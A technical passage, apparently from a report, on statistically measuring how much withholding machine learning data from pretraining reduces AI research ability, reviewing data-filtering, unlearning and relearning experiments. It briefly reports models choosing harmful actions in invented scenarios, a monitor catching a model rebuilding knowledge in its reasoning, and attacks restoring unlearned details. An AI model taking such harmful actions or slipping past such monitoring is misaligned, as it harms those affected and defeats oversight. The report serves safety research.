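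Multiple-choice scores also need to be rescaled before the log-odds are calculated, because a model with no ability can score 25% by guessing among four options. The rescaled score is (p − 0.25) / 0.75, which turns 40% into 20% and 25% into zero. Log-odds are undefined at zero, so for a model that scores at chance, the tester can say only that it shows no sign of the ability on this test.

### How uncertain the result is

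A benchmark's tasks are a sample of those it could have contained, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different S. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two models by their paired differences. For each task, the tester subtracts the filtered model's score from the baseline's, which cancels out much of the variation in difficulty between tasks. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. It measures how much the average would vary from one sample of tasks to another.

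Suppose that the research score in the running example comes from 60 tasks marked with partial credit, and that the paired differences have a standard deviation of 35 points. The comparison score comes from 400 tasks with a standard deviation of 40 points. With b = 1,

standard error of the research fall = 35 / √60 ≈ 4.5

standard error of the comparison fall = 40 / √400 = 2.0

standard error of S = √(4.5² + 2.0²) ≈ 4.9

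95% interval for S = 18.5 ± 1.96 × 4.9 ≈ 8.8 to 28.2.

The interval excludes zero, so the selective loss is unlikely to be due to chance in which tasks the tests included. But the interval is wide, and the true loss could be anywhere from half to one and a half times the estimate.

For other values of b, the tester multiplies the comparison standard error by b before squaring it. The uncertainty in b adds a third term, which is the fall in G multiplied by the standard error of b. If that standard error is 0.3, the third term in the running example is 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 points, which makes almost no difference. If a filter lowered G by 14 points, this term would be 4.2 points, nearly as large as the uncertainty from the research tasks.

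With seven research tasks, the number in RE-Bench, the standard error of the research fall grows to 35 / √7 ≈ 13.2 and the interval becomes 18.5 ± 26 points. This includes zero, so a 20-point fall on so few tasks can't show that the loss is selective. Even ±26 is too narrow, because the factor of 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, which requires many tasks. A t-distribution, which allows for the small sample, gives a factor of about 2.4 and an interval of roughly ±32 points.

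Repeated attempts at the same tasks help up to a point. Miller separates the variance into a part that comes from the choice of tasks and a part that comes from chance in the model's answers, and repetition reduces only the second part. The variance of the paired differences in the example is 35² = 1,225. If 400 of this comes from the choice of tasks and 825 from chance, five attempts per task by each model reduce it to

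400 + 825 / 5 = 565,

which is a standard deviation of about 24 points. With 60 tasks, the interval for S narrows from ±9.7 to about ±7.2. No number of attempts can reduce the standard deviation below 20, so after a few attempts the tester gains more from new tasks.

Related tasks can also make a test look more precise than it is. Miller found that standard errors on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, were about three times as large once he allowed for the grouping. PaperBench's thousands of requirements come from only 20 papers, and a model that misunderstands one paper may fail hundreds of them together. The tester should therefore treat each paper as one group and calculate the uncertainty from differences between papers. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does this calculation. According to work by Messing, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition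 Drift in Language Models* (2026), typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that were true of the running example, the real interval would be between ±16 and ±24 points, and at ±24 it would include zero.

All of this concerns two particular models. A claim about the filter has to allow for variation between training runs as well. If research scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points and comparison scores with one of 1 point, and the two vary independently, the differences between two models add a variance of

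2 × 3² + 2 × 1² = 20.

Adding the variance between runs, 20, to the variance of about 24.4 from the choice of tasks raises the standard error of S to √44.4 ≈ 6.7 and widens the interval to about 5.4 to 31.6. Four runs of each model would cut the added variance to 5 and narrow the interval to about 7.9 to 29.1. This calculation assumes that research and coding scores vary independently between runs. In practice, a run that turns out well at research may also turn out well at coding, which would make S vary less. A developer with several pairs of models can avoid the assumption by calculating S for each pair and measuring how much it varies.

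The tester can also check the procedure by calculating S for pairs of models where it should be close to zero. One pair is two baseline models from different training runs. Another is the baseline and a smaller unfiltered model that was not used to estimate b, since the smaller model has only a general loss. If S is 10 points for either pair, either b is wrong or the tests are poorly matched, and a similar S for the filtered model would be little evidence of a selective loss. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses a check of this kind, a null test on two samples from the same model.

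### Showing that coding and reasoning held

In the running example, the comparison score fell by 1.5 points with a standard error of 2.0. The 95% interval runs from a gain of 2.4 points to a fall of 5.4. The data are therefore compatible with a fall of 5 points, which users might well notice, even though a developer could truthfully report "no significant drop".

A test with fewer tasks is more likely to miss a drop. With 25 comparison tasks and the same standard deviation, the standard error is 8 points, so a measured drop of 15 points would not be statistically significant. Failing to find a significant drop is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

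To show that general ability held, the tester has to reverse the question. In an equivalence test, the tester fixes the largest acceptable difference in advance and then tries to rule out anything bigger. Only a fall matters here, so a one-sided version is enough (statisticians call it a non-inferiority test). Let the largest acceptable fall be 3 points. The claim succeeds if the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is below 3:

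1.5 + 1.645 × 40 / √n < 3

√n > 1.645 × 40 / 1.5 ≈ 43.9

n > 1,924.

So the tester needs about 1,900 comparison tasks, nearly five times the 400 in the example. With 400, the upper end is 1.5 + 1.645 × 2.0 ≈ 4.8, so the tester can claim that the fall was less than 5 points but not that it was less than 3.

Even 1,900 tasks may not be enough when planning a study, because this calculation takes the observed fall as given. If the true fall is 1.5 points, the observed one will be larger about half the time, and the test will then fail. Miller's formula for sample size allows for this by including power, the chance that a study finds what it is looking for. Adapted to a one-sided test with 80% power, it gives

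n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 40² / (3 − 1.5)² ≈ 4,400.

If the true fall is zero, the denominator is 3² and about 1,100 tasks are enough. Showing that the loss is selective therefore takes far fewer tasks when the filter does no general damage than when it does a little.

These numbers are feasible for tests of general knowledge, since MMLU has about 16,000 questions, but not for long programming tasks, since even the public version of SWE-Bench Pro has only 731. A tester can make up some of the difference by repeating attempts, giving partial credit, or adding short programming exercises. Otherwise, the tester should accept and report a wider margin, such as the weaker claim that coding fell by less than 6 points, which the data can support.

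For pass-or-fail tasks at the scores in the example, comparing the two averages without pairing would raise the standard deviation from 40 points to about 67, so the test would need about 2.8 times as many tasks.

Each comparison test needs its own score and its own equivalence test. When someone searches ten independent tests for a significant fall at the 5% level, there is about a 40% chance of finding at least one by luck (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Holm's procedure, a correction for multiple comparisons that *evalci* offers, guards against this by requiring stronger evidence for each fall. But applying it to the comparison tests makes real damage harder to detect, and a developer could then present the lack of significant results as good news. Equivalence tests don't need this correction if the claim is that performance held up in every subject, because that claim requires passing every test.

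Scores on comparison tests may also rise. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment on removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the filtered models ended up better at general subjects than the unfiltered one, because they were trained with the same compute on less biology and more of everything else. A rise in G makes S larger than the fall in R. If the comparison score in the running example had risen by 3 points, S would be 20 + 3 = 23 with b = 1. Adding those 3 points is correct if the model became more able in general, since it should then have done better at research too, but misleading if the replacement text only taught it more history. The tester should therefore always report the changes in R and G alongside S.

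### Expressing the loss as compute

A loss of 18 points is hard to interpret without knowing the test. Compute slowdown expresses the loss in training compute. It is the filtered model's training compute divided by the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same score.

Consider a different filtered model, trained with 10²⁵ operations, which scores 30% on the target tests. Unfiltered models trained with 10²² and 10²⁴ operations score 20% and 40%. The filtered model's score is halfway between, so on a logarithmic scale of compute it matches an unfiltered model trained with 10²³ operations. On the comparison tests it scores 64%, while unfiltered models trained with 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations score 55% and 65%. This puts it nine-tenths of the way up, at about 8 × 10²⁴ operations. The two slowdowns are

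target tests: 10²⁵ / 10²³ = 100

comparison tests: 10²⁵ / (8 × 10²⁴) = 1.25.

On AI research, the filtered model does only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a hundredth of the compute, a slowdown of 100. On coding and reasoning, it matches an unfiltered model trained with about four-fifths of the compute, a slowdown of about 1.25. Dividing the first slowdown by the second gives a selectivity of about 80. This calculation does not require an estimate of b, because each test has its own curve.

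Rathi and Radford also find the matching compute by interpolation, but they use prediction error instead of scores and logarithmic axes for both error and compute. In their appendix, they invert the ratio, putting the unfiltered model's compute in the numerator, so readers comparing results across papers should check which version each one uses.

A slowdown estimate can look more precise than it is. In the example, target scores rise by only 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute. If the filtered model's score is uncertain by 9 points either way, the matching compute is uncertain by a factor of 10^0.9 ≈ 8 either way, and the slowdown could be anywhere from about 13 to 800. If the filtered model scores below the smallest unfiltered model, the tester can only give a lower limit on the slowdown.

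The unfiltered models also have to share the filtered model's training methods. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 6 each year, with a wide range of uncertainty. If the unfiltered models used methods a year older, they would need about six times as much compute for the same score, and a true slowdown of 100 on the research tests would be measured as about 17. The slowdown on the comparison tests would also fall, from 1.25 to about 0.2, so the ratio of the two slowdowns would still be about 80. The ratio is therefore more reliable than either slowdown alone when the models are imperfectly matched, as long as the newer methods improved research and general ability equally.

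Mixing models of different ages causes another error. Ho and colleagues measured how much capability rises with the natural logarithm of training compute. Within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with one method, the slope was 0.12, 0.18 and 0.20. Across all models it was 0.22, which they consider biased upwards because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. A capability shortfall of 0.3 on their scale corresponds to a slowdown of

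e^(0.3 / 0.12) ≈ 12 with the lowest of these slopes, and e^(0.3 / 0.22) ≈ 4 with the highest.

The same measured loss can thus sound three times as large, depending on which unfiltered models the tester uses to convert it into compute.

### What each pattern of scores supports

Before running the filtered model, the tester should decide how to estimate b, which scale to use and how large a fall is acceptable. The scores will then fit one of a few patterns. In the table, "held" means that the scores on every comparison test passed the equivalence test.

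| Target tests | Comparison tests | Selective loss S | What the scores support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear fall | Held | Interval above zero | Measured research ability fell selectively. The tester still has to check whether it is easy to restore or concealed. |
| Clear fall | No significant fall, but too few tasks to show that they held | Interval above zero | The loss is selective, but some general damage is possible. The running example fits this pattern. |
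| Clear fall | Clear fall | Interval above zero | The filter lowered research ability most, but also did general damage. A narrower filter may do better. |
| Clear fall | Clear fall | Near zero, with a narrow interval | The model is weaker in general. Training a smaller model would have had much the same effect. |
| Apparent fall | Any result | Wide interval that includes zero | The test was too small to tell. More target tasks or training runs are needed. |
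| Clear fall | Rise | Interval above zero | Research ability fell, but the replacement text may have inflated S. |
| Little or no fall, with baseline scores in the middle of the range | Held | Near zero, with a narrow interval | Withholding had little effect on these tests. Machine learning data may have got past the filter, or the tasks may need little of it. |
| Little or no fall, with baseline scores near 0% or 100% | Any result | Not informative | The target tests could not have shown a loss. |
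| Little or no fall | Clear fall | Interval below zero | The filter harmed general skills more than research, or b is too high. |

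## What earlier data-filtering experiments measured

In experiments that filtered out medical, biological and weapons-related text, scores fell clearly on the target tests and little or not at all on the comparison tests. Someone withholding machine learning data would hope for the same pattern. Most of this evidence comes from four experiments.

| Experiment | Material removed | Model size (weights) | Target results | Comparison results |
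|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Documents on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Described only as "medium" | Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25% | No significant drop in science, general knowledge, mathematics, code or prose |
| EleutherAI | Documents on biology relevant to weapons | 6.9 billion | Fell to chance in one test format and also fell in another | No visible drop in general knowledge, ordinary biology or common sense |
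| Rathi and Radford | Medical documents, or only the medical tokens | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Near chance on two medical exams | Slight drop in biology with token filtering, none noticeable elsewhere |
| Shilov and colleagues | Spanish; biology | 64 million; 254 million | Higher prediction error on the removed subject than with ordinary filtering, if some labels were wrong | About 6% more compute for the same general performance (biology experiment) |

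These models are small by commercial standards. The tests also mostly measured knowledge, whereas AI research depends more on what a model can do over hours of work.

### How much ability the filters removed

A fall from 33.7% to 30.8% looks small, but only the part of each score above the 25% expected from guessing reflects knowledge. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the baseline model was 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model was 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above it. The share lost is

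2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%.

Chen and colleagues report both scores with an uncertainty of plus or minus 0.4 points. If these are independent standard errors, the 95% interval for the share of measured knowledge lost runs from about 22% to 44%. The loss is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but about two-thirds of the knowledge remained after filtering.

The baseline model also scored low, at about 12% after adjusting for guessing, compared with about 8% for the filtered model. It is therefore hard to tell from these results how the same filter would affect a model that answered most questions correctly.

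Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on synthetic documents, and a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did best with an F1 score of 0.96. It was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they used a much smaller model that scored 0.94. When they added the large model as a second step, the filter stopped working. The filtered model did slightly better on the weapons questions than the baseline. They suspect that real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones. A developer building a filter for machine learning data should therefore pretrain a small model on the filtered data and test that model before relying on a classifier's accuracy.

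EleutherAI, working with the UK AI Security Institute, found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Chen and colleagues also used. EleutherAI had trained its baseline model only until it passed 50%, so the ordinary score was a poor measure of what the model knew. The researchers made two stricter versions. For one, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For the other, they kept 1,076 questions but hid the list of options and calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer separately. The filtered models scored at chance on this second version. A tester who writes a multiple-choice quiz on machine learning should likewise check how well a model can do without seeing the questions.

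These results came from a crude filter that discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list of biology keywords, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Shilov and colleagues put the precision of EleutherAI's filtering at 44%, so more than half of the discarded documents were probably harmless. General scores still held steady, but the discarded documents were general web text, which is easier to replace than the numerical code that a broad machine learning filter would remove.

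### The 7,000-fold slowdown

Rathi and Radford report the largest effect. When they removed individual medical tokens, their largest model predicted medical articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 as much compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent unfiltered model used about 1/30 as much compute.

The gap arises because much medical text sits inside documents about something else. A history of a war may describe an outbreak of typhus in two sentences. A document filter must keep or discard the whole history, while a token filter can remove only the medical words. Over billions of documents, the medical sentences that a document filter keeps add up to a fair amount of information. Text about machine learning is probably scattered in the same way, for instance across business news and the documentation of ordinary software.

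Compute grows roughly with the square of model size, so a slowdown of 30 corresponds to a model √30 ≈ 5.5 times smaller, with about 330 million weights. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to a model √7,000 ≈ 84 times smaller, with about 21 million weights. It doesn't mean the model is 7,000 times worse at medicine. The smallest model trained had 61 million weights, so the 7,000 figure probably comes from extending the trend beyond the trained models, which makes it less certain than the figure of 30.

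Prediction error can also exaggerate a loss of ability. A model that has never had to predict medical words gives them very low probability, which raises its error on medical articles regardless of what else it understands. When Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a model, they allowed for this by training a small correction to each token's overall probability before measuring the error. A developer who measures prediction error on machine learning papers should make the same correction, because unfamiliar terms such as "softmax" could otherwise account for much of the apparent loss.

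The exam results don't depend on this correction. Rathi and Radford tested their largest models on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the United States medical licensing exam, and the filtered models scored near chance on both. Document filtering was enough to produce these scores, even though it caused a much smaller slowdown, so a low exam score could mean either a moderate loss or a severe one.

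They also asked open-ended questions like those people type into search engines, and had another language model grade the answers. Answers from the models trained with token filtering were about ten times less correct than the baseline's, or up to 20 times according to a figure caption. The models could repeat medical words from the question but almost always misused them. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. On non-medical requests, their answers were about as good as the baseline's.

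Biology was the only comparison subject in which performance fell, and it fell only slightly. Withholding machine learning data may cause larger drops in the subjects closest to machine learning, because more of their text overlaps with the withheld data.

### Confining a subject when the labels are unreliable

Shilov and colleagues designed their method for developers who can't label their data accurately. They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, in this case biology. When the model trains on a document labelled as biology, only the reserved weights change. When it trains on a document labelled as harmless, the reserved weights are off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

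Text without a confident label can change any weight, but unlabelled text on the unwanted subject mostly changed the reserved weights. Deleting those weights therefore removed much of what the model had learned from that text. As a result, in the Spanish experiment, the new method lost its effect more slowly than an ordinary filter, which lost much of its effect when even a few Spanish stories got past it. However, the model's English was slightly weaker with the new method.

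For the biology experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained on English Wikipedia and compared their method with two filters, one that removed only biology articles and one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general performance, their method left the model with a higher prediction error on biology than either filter did. They analysed the error token by token and found that it had risen across biology text, not just on a few unfamiliar words. But we can't tell from prediction error whether the model could still answer a biology question.

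This is not strictly withholding, because the model does train on the unwanted text. The method could still suit machine learning, where nobody can label every fragment of code correctly. A developer could also keep a capable copy from before the deletion for trusted users, but that copy would make a poor baseline model because it was not trained in the ordinary way.

### How well the comparison tests could detect damage

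Chen and colleagues, EleutherAI, and Rathi and Radford report either no significant drop or no noticeable drop on most of their comparison tests. This is a weaker claim than ruling out a drop of a stated size. The difference matters for Chen and colleagues' mathematics results, which were noisy, with scores rising or falling depending on how strictly they set the filter.

Only Chen and colleagues list code among their comparison tests, and they measured how well the model predicted existing code. A model could keep that score and still write worse programs, because one bad decision about how to organise a program can ruin it but hardly affects a prediction score averaged over every token. The four experiments therefore offer almost no evidence on whether a filtered model can still complete a software engineering task.

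### Removing knowledge and removing skill

Knowledge is the facts a model can recall, such as the batch size used in a well-known paper, while skill is what it can do, such as detecting that a test score is inflated because some test examples were also in the training data.

Filtering should remove knowledge more reliably than skill. A particular fact, such as the batch size used in a paper, appears in relatively few documents, and a model that has read none of them usually can't work it out. A skill draws on many documents, most of which may be about something else. For example, a model could learn to suspect that test examples have leaked into training data from a statistics textbook or an article on exam fraud, or by reasoning that a predictor shouldn't be tested on answers it has already seen.

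EleutherAI's researchers propose a related distinction, between knowledge and propensity, to explain why filtering worked for biology when other groups had got mixed results from filtering toxic text. Some models trained without toxic text were easier to manipulate into harmful answers, even after safety training. The researchers suggest that filtering works for scientific facts, which are precise and come from a small part of the training data. They think it works less well for a tendency such as being abusive, which requires no precise knowledge. AI research skill fits neither description well, because some of it requires precise knowledge but much of it comes from a large part of the training data.

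The four experiments can't establish how well filtering removes skill. EleutherAI notes that its test measures knowledge of facts related to biological risk and does not directly measure the ability to cause harm. Rathi and Radford similarly say that most evaluations in their field that suit small models test knowledge instead of capability. Their open health questions come closest to a practical task, but a good answer still consists mostly of facts.

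Withholding data might remove less skill than knowledge, but any skill it did remove could be slower to return. Restoring a skill may take practice, while anyone can supply a missing fact in a sentence. EleutherAI's filtered models did well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer.

### Experiments with AI text, arithmetic and programming

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed text about AI on a large scale to test whether reading about misbehaving AI systems makes a model more likely to misbehave. They trained a model with 6.9 billion weights after removing documents that matched a list of terms about AI or described intelligent machines negatively. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating some of the remaining documents. In invented scenarios, the model trained on the filtered data chose the harmful action 31%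 of the time, compared with 45% for the model trained on unfiltered data.

They then gave both models the same post-training and compared them on seven tests of general ability.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53% | 53% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 85% | 83% |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 35% | 35% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 66% | 65% |
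| IFEval (following instructions) | 62% | 61% |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 11% | 10% |
| CUTE (spelling and characters) | 33% | 28% |
| Average | 49% | 48% |

These results suggest that a developer can discard a large amount of text about AI with little loss of general ability. The mathematics score, which is the most relevant here, did not change. The largest drop was on a spelling test, and Tice and colleagues could not afford repeated training runs to check whether it was due to chance.

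The experiment is less informative about AI research. Tice and colleagues aimed to remove discussion of AI while preserving basic knowledge of it, and none of their seven tests covers programming or machine learning. Like O'Brien, Kitts and colleagues, they had an aim closer to the 2023 proposal's than to limiting AI research.

Tice and colleagues have published their models, so a tester could compare the filtered and unfiltered versions on machine learning questions and recent machine learning papers without training new ones. If the filtered model did clearly worse, that would be the first sign of how much machine learning knowledge a keyword filter can remove. The comparison would not test research ability, because models of this size, according to Tice and colleagues, can't use tools or reason over long contexts. Each of their pretraining runs took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, so training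 a new filtered model and a baseline of the same size for this test would take about 40,000, before any repeated runs.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues withheld a skill instead of a set of facts. They trained a small model on English text together with addition and subtraction problems, some written as equations and some as word problems. They trained a second model on the same data plus multiplication and division problems. Multiplying whole numbers is repeated addition, so a sufficiently capable model could have inferred it from the addition problems.

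Lee and colleagues took a model that had learned multiplication and trained it to imitate a model whose training data had been filtered to exclude multiplication, until their outputs were almost identical. When they then trained both models on multiplication problems, the imitator picked up the skill much faster. The filtered model seems to have lacked the skill, while the imitator had only stopped showing it. This is encouraging because it means that related practice does not automatically rebuild a withheld skill. But the models trained on arithmetic for only 1,000 steps, and a frontier model is much better at generalising from what it has practised.

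An experiment with historical text suggests the opposite. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, which contain no computer programs (Willison 2026, *Introducing talkie*). The developers' own report, also titled *Introducing talkie*, compares a series of these vintage models with models of the same architecture trained on web text. Each model gets 100 attempts at each problem in a test of writing short Python functions, with other Python functions in the prompt as examples.

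In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. A vintage model succeeded by changing the plus sign in the encoder's formula to a minus sign. This is much simpler than software engineering, but the task required recognising that decoding reverses encoding and finding the one symbol to change. General reasoning and a few examples were enough, without any programming in the training data.

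Cybersecurity would be the best comparison for AI research because hacking also depends heavily on ordinary coding skill. No published experiment appears to have filtered cybersecurity text from pretraining and then measured the model's skill at both hacking and ordinary programming. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities this closely tied to useful ones.

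### Why withholding might work better than these results suggest

Research projects can magnify a modest loss of knowledge. Suppose that a filter removes a third of the machine learning facts that a model would otherwise know, about the share lost in Chen and colleagues' experiment. If a project requires four such facts, and the filtered model is equally likely to lack any of them, it knows all four in only

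(2/3)⁴ ≈ 20%

of the projects for which the baseline model knows them all. The real fall would probably be smaller, because an agent can often notice that something is missing and find another way. But a quiz that asks about one fact at a time could easily understate the damage to research.

The four experiments filtered only text, but a developer who withholds machine learning data also leaves out the tasks on which the model would have practised research. That practice may matter more for skill than any number of papers. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, practice carried over poorly between mathematics and code. If it carries over as poorly between other subjects, practice in web development may not do much to help a model diagnose a failed training run. The comparison is imperfect, since the models in that paper had skipped pretraining and had little general knowledge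 to connect the two subjects.

Rathi and Radford also argue that even if a very capable model can reconstruct what it never read, it would have to do much of this in its written reasoning, where a classifier monitoring the model has more chance to notice it. The reasoning would also take time, so a research agent that has to rediscover standard methods before each experiment is less useful than one that remembers them. A test with no limit on time or tokens might still score the two equally.

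### Why coding and mathematics might rebuild the ability

The subjects in the earlier experiments were unusually easy to isolate. A model can't learn Spanish from a collection of English stories, or work out the symptoms of a disease from its knowledge of databases. Much of machine learning, however, follows from subjects that the developer intends to keep. Backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how each weight affects a network's error, is an application of the chain rule from calculus. Engineers use gradient descent to design aircraft wings, and statisticians worried about fitting noise long before anyone trained a large neural network. A model that is good at mathematics and programming therefore already has most of the knowledge that machine learning draws on.

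There is little evidence that models would assemble these parts. Talkie's decoder and the bits of French that GPT-2 picked up from English web pages show that models can do something with very little relevant data. *Open Technical Problems* raises but does not answer the question of whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved. Lee and colleagues' small model, however, did not progress from addition to multiplication. The disagreement is mainly about scale. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, up to 1.8 billion weights, but none of their models could reason at length, run an experiment or learn from the result. A frontier model can do all three, and trial and error is a good way to rediscover a method that works.

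The earlier results probably carry over to knowledge of the literature, so a filtered frontier model should do much worse on questions about published methods and their results. They probably don't carry over to implementation, because the code from which a model learns it stays in the training data. Experiment design and debugging lie somewhere between, and the existing experiments give little basis for predicting how much filtering would affect them. A developer who tested only knowledge of machine learning would therefore probably overstate how much research ability the filter had removed.

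A developer could use two filters, as Shilov and colleagues did for biology, to measure directly how much neighbouring subjects help a model rebuild research ability. The narrow filter would remove machine learning data, and the wide filter would also remove statistics and numerical computing. If the neighbouring subjects help, the model trained with the wide filter should have the larger selective loss. The following scores are invented, and the general score leaves out the neighbouring subjects because the wide filter removes them on purpose.

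| Model | AI research | General coding and reasoning | Selective loss with b = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 66% | – |
| Narrow filter | 42% | 65% | 8 − 1.4 × 1 = 6.6 points |
| Wide filter | 30% | 60% | 20 − 1.4 × 6 = 11.6 points |

The wide filter lowers the research score by another 12 points, 7 of which would be expected from the further decline in general ability. The other 5 points estimate how much research ability the model with the narrow filter had gained from statistics and numerical computing.

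## Testing how easily the ability can be restored

If a filtered model scores 30% on research tasks, that score measures only its performance with one prompt and one set of tools. The model may have more research ability than that, or may regain some with little effort. Testers look for this residual ability through elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out a model's best performance. They give the baseline model the same help at every step, because most kinds of help raise the scores of unfiltered models too. A higher score from the filtered model therefore does not by itself mean that the gap has closed.

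### Six tests in order of cost

It makes sense to begin with the test that requires the fewest resources, because more people could repeat it. If the tester went straight to fine-tuning and the gap closed, nobody would know whether a few pages of documentation would have been enough.

| Test | What it adds | What was probably missing if the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts and more attempts | Clearer instructions, solved examples, repeated tries | Very little; the first test had failed to bring the ability out |
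| Stronger scaffold | Saved notes, checks for unfinished work, more time | Persistence and organisation |
| Papers and documentation in the prompt | Facts that the task needs | Knowledge that the model can use as soon as it reads it |
| Web access | A search tool in place of chosen documents | The same knowledge, which the model also knew how to find |
| Fine-tuning on research text | Training on withheld papers and code | Knowledge too extensive to pick up from a prompt |
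| Reinforcement learning on research tasks | Practice, with successful attempts reinforced | Skill |

Better prompts mostly help by correcting a model's misunderstanding of the task. EleutherAI put 16 solved questions before each test question about biology relevant to weapons. Its models trained on filtered data still did worse than the baseline, and the filter remained most effective in the test format without visible answer options. Solved examples show a model what kind of answer is expected but supply few facts, so the filtered models probably lacked the knowledge.

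Extra attempts can change the gap without restoring any ability. Suppose that the baseline model solves a task in 20% of attempts and the filtered model in 5%. The chance of at least one success is then

10 attempts: 1 − 0.80¹⁰ ≈ 89% and 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

50 attempts: 1 − 0.80⁵⁰ ≈ 100% and 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

The gap grows from 15 points to 49 and then shrinks to 8, though neither model has changed, so the tester should report scores for several numbers of attempts. Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds also assumes that somebody can recognise the successful one. Recognising it takes judgment in open-ended research, so the model should have to choose one result to submit.

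The tester has to separate a scaffold's effect on persistence from the effect of any advice it gives. If a scaffold that only saves notes and keeps the model working closes the gap, the filtered model had mainly become worse at finishing long tasks. If the gap closes only when the scaffold also gives machine learning advice, such as to tune the learning rate before changing the architecture, the model did lack the know-how, but a few lines of advice can replace it.

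### Withheld papers in the prompt

EleutherAI's filtered models could use withheld information when the prompt included it. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about 1,000 abstracts from papers on the filtered subject. A filtered model scored close to chance without the abstracts, but almost as well as the baseline when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. EleutherAI suggests that the small remaining gap may exist because a model does best when it can combine information in the prompt with what it learned in training.

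AI research agents normally read as they work. An agent may start from a paper, look up a function in a library's documentation, and search for an error message when the program crashes. If such documents restore most of the lost ability, withholding machine learning data offers little protection against an agent with a search tool, even if the agent scores very low without one.

Even in an offline test, an agent may find some of the withheld material on the test machine. Installing PyTorch, for example, also installs its source code, which includes explanations of optimisers and network layers that the agent can read. The tester should list what is on the machine and, where possible, run one version of the test with those explanations removed.

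EleutherAI's result probably overstates how much research ability reading can restore. The researchers asked for questions that a non-expert with the abstract would find trivial, so the test measured whether a model could find an answer in a short passage. A model can learn from a passage which learning rate others have used, but it is less likely to learn to recognise that a training curve has gone flat because of a fault in the data.

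Talkie, the vintage language model that solved some simple Python problems from examples in its prompt, is a more demanding case. Sloan (2026) argues in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)* that a clever person from the 1930s could learn to program in Python, but that talkie can't, "not really". A larger model with better reasoning might do much more with the same examples, so the tester has to measure how much the filtered model itself can learn from them.

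To find out whether the filtered model lacks the facts or doesn't know what to look for, the tester can compare how well it does when an expert chooses its documents with how well it does when it has to search an archive itself. These scores are invented.

| Documents supplied | Baseline model | Filtered model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Chosen by an expert for each task | 54% | 46% | 8 points |
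| Searchable archive | 53% | 38% | 15 points |

The chosen documents close 12 points of the gap, and the archive closes 5. The filtered model could use much of the knowledge it lacked when given the right documents, but it often failed to find them in the archive. A person who knows the field could make up for that by telling the model what to read.

The first test should use a fixed archive rather than the live web, so that both models search the same material and the tester can remove solutions to the test tasks. A second test should allow live web access, which a working agent would have. In both tests, the tester should record how much each model reads. If the filtered model matches the baseline only after reading three times as much, withholding has made it slower and more expensive to use, even though the scores are equal.

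### How much training it took to restore filtered subjects

Relearning means regaining a removed ability through further training on the withheld subject. Researchers often compare filtering with unlearning, which is further training meant to remove specific information from a model that has already learned it. Unlearning often hides the information instead of erasing it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models to store the personal details of invented people in known weights, then checked whether unlearning methods changed those weights. The methods targeted the weights very imprecisely, even when the models had stopped giving out the details, and attacks could bring the details back.

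Four experiments measured how much text on the removed subject it took to bring a model level with an unfiltered one.

| Experiment | Ability removed after training | Documents filtered out | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues: biology, 254 million weights | 13 million tokens | 85 million (narrow filter), 92 million (wide filter) | 92 million when biology was confined to weights that were then deleted |
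| Rathi and Radford: medicine, 1.8 billion weights | Used as the unit of comparison | 1.5 times as many tokens | 3 times as many with loss masking, 13 times with token removal |
| Glarou and Jaggi: medicine, 1.03 billion weights | No comparable figure | 0.10 million | 0.23 million with token removal |
| EleutherAI: biology relevant to weapons, 6.9 billion weights | A small amount | Still below the baseline after about 300 million | – |

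In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, the filtered models had to relearn biology almost from the beginning. Their Wikipedia data contained 3.7 billion tokens, of which 3.7%, or about 137 million, were biology. The model with the narrow filter therefore needed

85 / 137 ≈ 62%

as much biology text as the filter had been meant to remove. The unlearned model needed about 9%, which suggests that most of its knowledge was still there.

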